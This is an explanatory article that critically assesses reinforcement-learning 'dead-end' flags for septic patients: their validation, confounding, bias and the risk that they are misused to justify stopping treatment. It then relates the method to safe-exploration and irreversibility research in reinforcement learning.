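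A true D-value assumes the best possible care, so it shouldn't depend on how doctors in Boston usually treat patients. This is an advantage over a mortality score, which a hospital with better or worse care than Boston's would have to recalibrate.

The estimates depend on local prescribing habits, though. In the earlier example of 1,000 similar patients, the program estimated a 43% risk for a harmless high dose because doctors gave it mainly to the severely ill. Suppose another hospital gives the high dose to all such patients. Only 16% will die, but the software will put a red flag on all 1,000.

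A flagged patient is also less likely to die where the overall death rate is lower. In the septic-shock study, about 80% of patients whose treatment was flagged at 24 hours died, assuming records were of similar length for survivors and non-survivors. If the flag rates in those two groups were the same among the 2021 patients, 9.6% of whom died, the figure would be 56%.

Some sepsis alerts have already failed in this way. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a commercial alert on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Even within one hospital, a program that suits one department may not suit another. The survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes a study of the AI Clinician in emergency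 departments, which looked at missing data, the timing of measurements, uncertain diagnoses and differences in treatment. All four would affect dead-end flags too.

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, sets out the steps between a result on past records and a tool that doctors can trust. After testing the software at other sites, researchers run a silent trial, in which it runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. Clinicians then use it on a limited basis before a controlled study. Zhao treats good results on past records as early evidence, and the dead-end studies are at that stage. A silent trial would show whether the software flags patients before doctors start to worry about them, which can't be determined from the records. Researchers could ask doctors every few hours which patients worried them and compare the times with the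 flags.

Later steps would test how staff respond to the warnings as well as the software itself, because the patient's treatment depends on both. Doctors may accept a warning, delay acting on it or ignore it. Even a correct warning could have no effect if doctors are used to overriding them.

### SOFA and ordinary mortality scores

Hospitals already judge how sick a patient is with scores such as SOFA, which rates each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 24. Fatemi and colleagues argue that SOFA can't identify dead-ends because most septic patients already have a high score. They add that their method's values fell more steeply than SOFA around the first flag and varied less between patients, and that the method, unlike SOFA, is provable.

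None of this shows that the method predicts better. Patients' median SOFA score was 5, and a quarter scored 8 or above, so the scores had plenty of room to rise. The method's values varied less than SOFA scores partly because the researchers aligned patients at the moment those values first crossed a threshold. The values therefore had to be close together at that point, while SOFA scores did not. The proofs apply to true D-values, not to a network's estimates of them.

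SOFA is also one of the 44 inputs to the 2021 networks. With 43 other measurements and the patient's history, the networks should do better than SOFA alone. A more demanding comparison is with a program that has the same inputs but is trained only to predict death.

Nobody appears to have compared these methods directly with supervised learning. Fatemi and colleagues don't expect supervised learning to match their method's results, but they didn't test this. Killian and colleagues compared DistDeD only with the original method and with versions of itself. *Beyond Prediction* lists a supervised model that predicted death from sepsis with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, using 3,535 patients from MIMIC-IV. DistDeD's area was 0.79, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the patients differed and DistDeD was scored on whether it flagged a survivor at any hour of the stay, which gives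 it many more chances to be wrong than a single prediction does.

A fair test would compare the reinforcement learning alert with a mortality predictor trained on the same patients and the same state summary. The main remaining difference would be that reinforcement learning assumes the best available treatment at each later step. If the predictor did as well at the same false alarm rate, hospitals would have no reason to use reinforcement learning for the alert, although it might still help in comparing doses.

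The two kinds of estimate could also be more useful together. Suppose two patients both have a 40% risk of death under usual care, but the best care would reduce the risk to 5% for one and only 38% for the other. A mortality score would rank them equally, while a doctor would want to see the first patient at once. The gap between the usual-care risk and the D-value would identify that patient. But the gap would also contain the errors of both estimates, and confounding could create a gap where none exists.

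### A reason to stop treatment?

Fatemi and colleagues write that their work should "never be used in isolation to exclude patients from being treated", for example by refusing admission or blindly withholding treatments. Killian and colleagues repeat the prohibition for DistDeD. Fatemi and colleagues also say that a flag is not a yes-or-no decision about treating, though a doctor or a family could easily take "medical dead-end" to mean that further treatment is pointless.

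A committee allocating the last intensive-care bed would consider the flag alongside age and other illnesses, so it could say it had not used the flag "in isolation" even if the flag determined who got the bed.

Public descriptions make the misunderstanding more likely. MIT News described a red flag as a sign that the patient very probably won't recover, although red flags start at an estimated 25% risk of death.

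In the first of the 2021 case histories, for example, the family asked for full support, including a ventilator. About 15 hours later, in the evening, staff were expecting the patient's brother and wondering about comfort care. Doctors who had just seen the program's risk estimate jump might well have talked to him differently.

Doctors and ethicists have argued for decades about when treatment is futile. Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen (1990), in *Medical Futility*, proposed that doctors call a treatment futile if it had been useless in the last 100 cases. They also counted as futile any treatment that only preserves permanent unconsciousness or leaves a patient entirely dependent on intensive care. Critics objected that the patient should decide which lives or chances are worth pursuing. A treatment that works 3% of the time could also fail 100 times in a row, and some families would take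 that chance.

In their 2015 statement *Responding to Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments in Intensive Care Units*, the American Thoracic Society and four other professional societies used the word "futile" more narrowly, only for treatment that cannot achieve its physiological purpose. For other disputes they recommended a fair process, with a second opinion and review by a hospital committee.

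Dead-end flags meet neither standard. Roughly one in eight patients who had a red flag for more than eight hours survived, which is far from 100 failures in 100 cases. The flags also don't measure whether a drug can still raise the patient's blood pressure, or what kind of life the patient would accept.

A reliable sign that death was unavoidable could spare a dying patient days of painful treatment. But it should be shown only when death is almost certain, whereas an early warning has to go off while most patients can still be saved. A hospital that used one flag for both would be showing families a warning designed for patients with a good chance of survival.

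### Different groups of patients

Fatemi and colleagues did not check whether the method works equally well for different groups of patients. The networks in both dead-end papers take age and gender as inputs, but not ethnicity. Their performance can still differ by ethnicity because other inputs, such as oxygen saturation from a fingertip sensor, can be less accurate for some groups. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) found that when the sensor showed 92% to 96%, blood tests put the true level below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A reading that is too high makes the patient appear healthier than they are, so the network's warning may come late.

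Decisions to stop treatment could also lead the program to flag equally ill groups differently. Suppose two groups of 100 patients are equally ill, and 20 in each would die under full treatment. In the first group, staff and families stop treatment for ten patients whose outlook is the same as the rest. Those ten die, along with 18 of the other 90, so the recorded risk is 28% in the first group and 20% in the second. The program would then give the first group red flags and the second yellow flags. If the groups differ by age, the network can learn the difference because age is one of its inputs. Zhao describes how such a system can reinforce unequal care, because a group that receives less care has worse outcomes, which then seem to justify giving it less.

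The existing data are too small to rule out much of this. The 2021 test had 273 non-survivors at four hours before the end. If 56% of them were men, as in the whole cohort, the difference between how often the method flagged dying men and dying women would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Patients under 30 made up less than 4% of the cohort, so probably ten or fewer of the non-survivors in the test were that young.

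## How does avoiding dead-ends relate to irreversible mistakes in safe reinforcement learning?

Entering a dead-end is the most serious kind of irreversible mistake, because only the bad outcome can follow. Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep programs from doing damage while they learn, and researchers in the field were studying irreversible mistakes years before Fatemi and colleagues brought the idea to hospital records. Most programs in that field can try an action and see what happens. The same mathematics gives weaker protection when learning from records, because the program can't test actions itself.

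### When a mistake may be final

A program that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar actions, and the usual methods steer it towards states it has rarely visited. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that the guarantees behind these methods depend on ergodicity, the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. Under that assumption, the program can eventually recover from any mistake, but physical systems rarely satisfy it. For example, a model helicopter that has crashed can't take off again, and a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift can't get back up.

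Moldovan and Abbeel's solution is to explore only in ways that keep a route home open. Imagine that someone may recall the program at a random moment T. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy, π_r, that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\Pr(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta$$

Here s₀ is the home state and S_T is the state the program is in when it is recalled. The average is over the program's beliefs (β) about how its environment might work.

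In one example, a rover moves on a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It can go down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. Suppose it could move to a square from which the only way back crosses ground it has not yet seen. One of the five possible heights of that ground would block the return, so the move is acceptable if δ, the required probability of being able to return, is 0.8 but not if it is 1.

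The same return policy has to work in every environment that is possible given the program's information. Suppose the way back is up in one possible environment and left in another, and the program has no information about which one it is in. A way back certainly exists, but the program is not guaranteed to find it.

Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore solve a stricter version that is easier to compute, using the average transition probabilities and subtracting a penalty wherever they are uncertain.

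They tested it on a height map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, with a simulated rover that could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. They scored it by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious setting learned more than twice as much. A version that used the average probabilities without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained rover, even at a δ of 0.98. This matters for the medical method because a D-value is also based on a single best guess about how patients respond, without accounting for the uncertainty in that guess.

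*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later extended the approach with a program that starts from a few states known to be safe and expands outwards, trying only actions already known to meet the safety limit. The program offers similar guarantees about being able to return and needs less computation, but it assumes that each action has a single, fixed result.

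### The bridge effect

In their 2019 paper on games, Fatemi and colleagues focused less on damage to machines than on the training a program wastes in dead-ends. If rewards are also far from the start, the program may almost never reach a reward. They called this combination of dead-ends and distant rewards the bridge effect.

*Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application for the same method, defines the bridge effect more exactly. The effect exists if a program that moves at random is more likely to enter a dead-end than to reach a reward, however many moves it makes. The method is tested on a game in which the player crosses a narrow bridge. Any step off the bridge starts a fall that lasts a random number of moves, and no signal marks the moment when the player can no longer win.

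The table shows how quickly the problem grows in a simple version where each square offers four moves, two along the bridge and two off it, and moving back from the first square leaves the player in place. The middle column gives the average number of attempts that a player moving at random needs to cross once. The last column gives the average number of moves needed by a player who also moves at random but never steps off.

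| Squares | Random player: attempts | Player who avoids falls: moves |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | about 30,000 | 72 |
| 11 | about 410,000 | 110 |
| 15 | about 80 million | 210 |
| 25 | about 42 trillion | 600 |

Here, learning what to avoid saves an exponential amount of work, because a player that has learned which moves are fatal will stumble across the bridge within a single long attempt, even without knowing where the reward is. A program learning from hospital records does not get this exponential saving.

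The 2019 method learns this with a second set of values, which work in the same way as the later D-values. The security condition at this stage covered only moves into dead-ends, and the medical paper added immediate death. The program turns the cap on each move, again one plus its value, into a rule called the secure random walk:

$$\eta(s,a) = \frac{1+q_e(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\big(1+q_e(s,a')\big)}$$

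Here η(s, a) is the probability of choosing move a in state s, and q_e is the learned value. If every move has a value of −1, the program chooses each with equal probability.

All values start at 0, so every move is equally likely at first, which Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call a "presumption of innocence". Suppose that after some falls, the two moves off the bridge have values of −0.5 while the moves along it are still at 0. The program now steps off a third of the time instead of half. When the values reach −0.95, it steps off about 5% of the time.

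According to the patent application, the secure random walk always respects the cap, but as with treatments, this is possible only if the caps add up to at least 1. The bridge game meets that condition because the moves along the bridge keep caps close to 1.

In the tests, ordinary Q-learning with three standard ways of exploring could take millions of attempts to learn bridges of 11 to 15 squares. With the secure random walk, the program learned a bridge of 25 squares in fewer than 3,000 attempts. The inventors estimated that ordinary Q-learning would need tens of millions, but the calculation above suggests this is far too low if the program moves at random until its first reward. Learning slowed when the program sometimes chose the moves it currently estimated to be most rewarding instead of following the secure walk.

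Avoiding dead-ends doesn't stop the program from finding the best strategy, because the 2019 method defines a dead-end as a state with no rewards left to find. Ordinary Q-learning still provably converges on the best values, provided the program keeps visiting all the other states.

Fatemi and colleagues also compared the secure random walk with standard exploration methods on a harder game, Atari's *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, go down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to reach the first key. A standard neural-network program that explored with occasional random moves scored 0 after 200 million frames. The bridge game gives clearer evidence about dead-ends because the researchers know exactly which squares are fatal.

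### What the hospital version gave up

In the game, a program corrects its mistakes about danger. Suppose it gives a fatal move a value of −0.2. It keeps choosing the move, and each choice ends in a fall that lowers the value. If every fall moves the value a tenth of the way towards −1, 20 falls bring it to about −0.90. The program also corrects the value of a harmless move that it rated −0.8 after bad luck, because it still tries that move now and then and the results raise its value. The falls use only computing time.

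In a game, a program that starts by assuming every move is safe soon finds the harmful ones by testing them. A program learning from hospital records can't try doses that doctors didn't give, so it could keep assuming indefinitely that an untested treatment is safe.

Using the warnings could make this worse. If doctors stop giving a harmless dose because the program wrongly flags it, later records will contain fewer patients who received it. Those records would then provide even less evidence to correct the error when the program is retrained.

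A game-playing program chooses its moves using only what it observes, so no hidden factor influences both a move and its result. A move therefore doesn't look dangerous just because the program tends to make it in bad positions. Doctors, however, respond to signs that the records leave out, so a treatment can look dangerous because sicker patients tend to receive it. This problem, called confounding by indication, arose when the medical version learned from records instead of exploration, so the 2019 proofs did not have to address it.

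The 2019 exploration method used knowledge of dead-ends to find the best policy. In the medical paper, Fatemi and colleagues have a more modest aim. They set no ordinary reward for the patient and do not look for a best policy. They also introduce rescue states, which the exploration method does not have.

### Irreversible, unsafe and dead-end states

The words "irreversible", "unsafe" and "dead-end" often appear together in this research, but they describe different things. An irreversible state is one that no later action can undo. An unsafe state breaks a limit that somebody has set, such as a minimum blood pressure. A dead-end is a state from which the bad outcome is certain. A patient can be in any one of these without being in all three:

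| Patient | Irreversible? | Breaks a limit of 65 mmHg? | Dead-end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure falls to 55 for an hour, then recovers | No | Yes | No |
| Surgeons amputate an infected leg, and pressure is normal | Yes | No | No |
| Leaves intensive care alive | Yes, in the model | No | No |
| Has absorbed a lethal dose of radiation but still feels well | Yes | No | Yes |
| In shock that no treatment can reverse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

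Discharge is irreversible in the model because the record ends there, although a real patient may come back. A rule against irreversible actions would therefore forbid sending patients home, and it would also forbid life-saving amputations.

Limits can miss a dead-end. In the radiation case, all the patient's readings may be normal for days after death has become unavoidable. In the first row, the patient has a dangerous reading but can still recover.

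Changes within a dead-end can be reversible. For example, a dying patient's blood pressure may fall, rise and fall again. The irreversible step is the move from a state where recovery is possible to one where it isn't.

*First-Order Dead End Situations for Policy Guidance in Relational Problems*, which deals with programs that learn while acting, compares two definitions of safety. Moldovan and Abbeel's is about returning to the starting state, and that of Fatemi and colleagues is about avoiding a bad ending. Returning to the start makes sense for a rover, but not for a septic patient, who was already ill on arrival. If we replace the starting state with recovery, the two definitions nearly coincide. The best chance of "returning" from a state is then the highest achievable probability of recovery, which is the R-value of the best treatment.

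### Learning where the boundary is

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, by Xiao Zhang and colleagues, comes closest to Dead-end Discovery. Its main example is a car approaching an obstacle at 20 metres per second. The brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 20 metres away, the car is in a dead-end even though it has not hit anything yet.

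An earlier method, Recovery RL, estimated a state's risk by how often the learning program itself crashed from there. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who drives off several narrow roads and concludes that all narrow roads are dangerous. They instead train a second policy only to avoid failure, and they measure risk under that policy. When the estimated risk of an action is too high, the second policy takes over. The two risk estimates differ in the same way as a mortality score and a D-value.

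If every action has a fixed result, a threshold on discounted risk provably separates dead-ends from safe states. Let H be the largest number of steps between entering a dead-end and failing, and let γ be the discount factor. The lowest achievable discounted risk is then 0 in a safe state and at least γ to the power H − 1 in a dead-end. With γ at 0.99 and H at 18, that gap is at least 0.84, so the program can tell the two apart even with large errors in its risk estimates.

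That gap exists only when actions have fixed results, so that a failure is either avoidable or certain. Most septic patients lie between the two, and a patient with a 40% risk under the best care would fall in the middle of the gap. Zhang and colleagues set a low threshold in practice because their simulated robots also face some uncertainty.

Their method first trained its estimate of risk on two million recorded steps, half of them from random actions. The robots then learned to reach a target without entering forbidden areas, and each attempt ended at the first violation. This table shows the number of violations during that learning and the score afterwards:

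| Method | Simple robot: violations | Simple robot: score | Four-legged robot: violations | Four-legged robot: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 12,375 | 12.6 | 31,450 | 17.0 |
| Recovery RL | 408 | 1.2 | 546 | 7.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 236 | 14.1 | 706 | 7.0 |

On the simple robot, measuring risk under the best avoiding policy led to fewer violations and a much higher score than Recovery RL. On the four-legged robot, it led to more violations than Recovery RL and no better score. The advantage probably depends on how well the program can learn to recover, which is harder with four legs.

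Zhang and colleagues also handle unrecorded actions in a way the dead-end studies could copy. They estimate the best value of a state from the actions in the data, instead of taking a maximum over all possible actions. For sepsis, that would exclude doses that similar patients never received from the calculation. A dead-end would then mean only that no recorded treatment works, which is a weaker but better-supported claim.

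The robots' second policy may still try an unrecorded action if every recorded one leads to failure. Zhang and colleagues reason that an unknown action is better than a certainly dangerous one because it might be safe. That is sensible for a simulated robot, but in a hospital it would mean giving a dying patient an untested dose based on an estimate that the records can't support.

### Labels from successes

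*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan et al., 2019) uses successful runs to separate catastrophic actions, after which success is impossible, from feasible ones. Every action in a successful run must have been feasible. A failed run shows much less, since any of its actions might have been catastrophic, or none of them. The program therefore learns from actions that are either known to be feasible or unlabelled.

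The sepsis records suit this approach well because about 90% of the patients in the 2021 study survived, so we know that none of their treatments led into a dead-end. The treatments given to the patients who died are unlabelled.

Feasibility is a low standard. A dose that cuts a patient's chance of survival from 90% to 10% is still feasible if the patient survives. A D-value reflects that drop, and Fatemi and colleagues describe their formal account of dead-ends and security as the main difference between the two methods.

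Irpan and colleagues wanted to judge whole policies from past data. They prove that a policy's failure rate is at most the sum, over all steps, of the chance that it is in a feasible state times the chance that it then leaves the feasible states. If at each step a policy had a 1% chance of choosing a catastrophic treatment and a 0.5% chance of reaching a catastrophic state through bad luck, its failure rate over 18 steps would be at most 27%.

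"Catastrophic" and "dead-end" mean the same thing only if a run must end in either success or failure. If success means going home and the only possible outcome is transfer to long-term care on a ventilator, the patient is in a catastrophic state but not a dead-end.

### Learning what can be undone

Reversibility-aware methods don't need any outcome. *When to Ask for Help* describes using them to keep a program away from irreversible states and to guide it towards states that are hard to reach. The paper itself aims to reduce how often a person has to step in while a robot practises without being reset after each attempt.

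The best-known version, from Grinsztajn and colleagues in 2021, trains a network to guess which of two moments in a run came first. If a vase is whole in one picture and broken in the other, the whole vase came first, because broken vases don't mend themselves. When the network can always tell the order, the change is probably irreversible.

A network that infers irreversibility from the order of events would make some mistakes on hospital records. Doctors usually take blood for testing before they give antibiotics, so the order is predictable for reasons unrelated to irreversibility. The network would also treat a patient going home much like a patient dying, since both always come last. It could still be useful for spotting permanent harm, such as kidneys that never recover, which the dead-end method ignores if the patient lives.

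### Boundaries from a model or a limit

Engineers who know how a system moves can calculate the boundary instead of learning it. Reachability analysis, a technique from control theory, finds the states from which a controller can't be sure of avoiding failure under the worst disturbance that might occur. On a wet road, the car in the example might slow by only 4 metres per second every second, so it would need 50 metres to stop. If the controller doesn't know whether the road is wet, reachability analysis marks everything within 50 metres as unsafe. Only the last 25 metres are a dead-end in the sense Fatemi and colleagues use, because from farther away the car can still stop if the road is dry.

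Worst-case analysis works poorly in intensive care. Any patient might have a fatal blood clot under any treatment, so it would mark every patient as unsafe. Reachability analysis also needs a reliable model of the system. Moldovan and Abbeel describe versions built for linear systems with bounded disturbances, but nobody has a comparable model of a septic patient.

Constrained reinforcement learning seeks the highest reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the expected number of hours with low blood pressure, below a limit set in advance. Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (2025), a medical version, learns treatment policies from records. It keeps the policy within the range of patients and treatments that the records cover, and adds a cost based on medical knowledge of safe physiological limits.

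This approach lets doctors forbid known dangers even if the records contain few examples of them. But it protects patients only from dangers that somebody has thought of, and a limit may be impossible to meet. For example, no policy can keep the risk of death below 10% for a patient whose risk is 30% under the best care. Dead-end Discovery would report the 30% risk and raise a red flag.

### What the methods could borrow from each other

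The medical method could be useful to roboticists who have records of failures but cannot safely produce more. It needs only the outcome of each run, so nobody has to label individual states or write down limits. Because it does not discount, it also gives a dead-end a value of −1 however long the failure takes, whereas Zhang and colleagues' threshold depends on knowing the longest possible delay before failure.

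Dead-end Discovery has no equivalent of the policy that takes over in the robot experiments. It also judges one treatment at a time. If a patient is otherwise out of danger, a dose with a 5% risk of death never gets even a yellow flag, but the risk accumulates if doctors give that dose in every four-hour window, like the small repeated losses that Tang and colleagues studied.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that marking individual states and actions as safe can't prevent irreversible mistakes, because the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. They constrain the whole policy instead. For sepsis, a hospital would need to estimate the risk of the next dose together with the doses its doctors are likely to give afterwards. That requires a model of what doctors do as well as an estimate of the best care, and hospital records are much better evidence of what doctors do than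 of what care is best.
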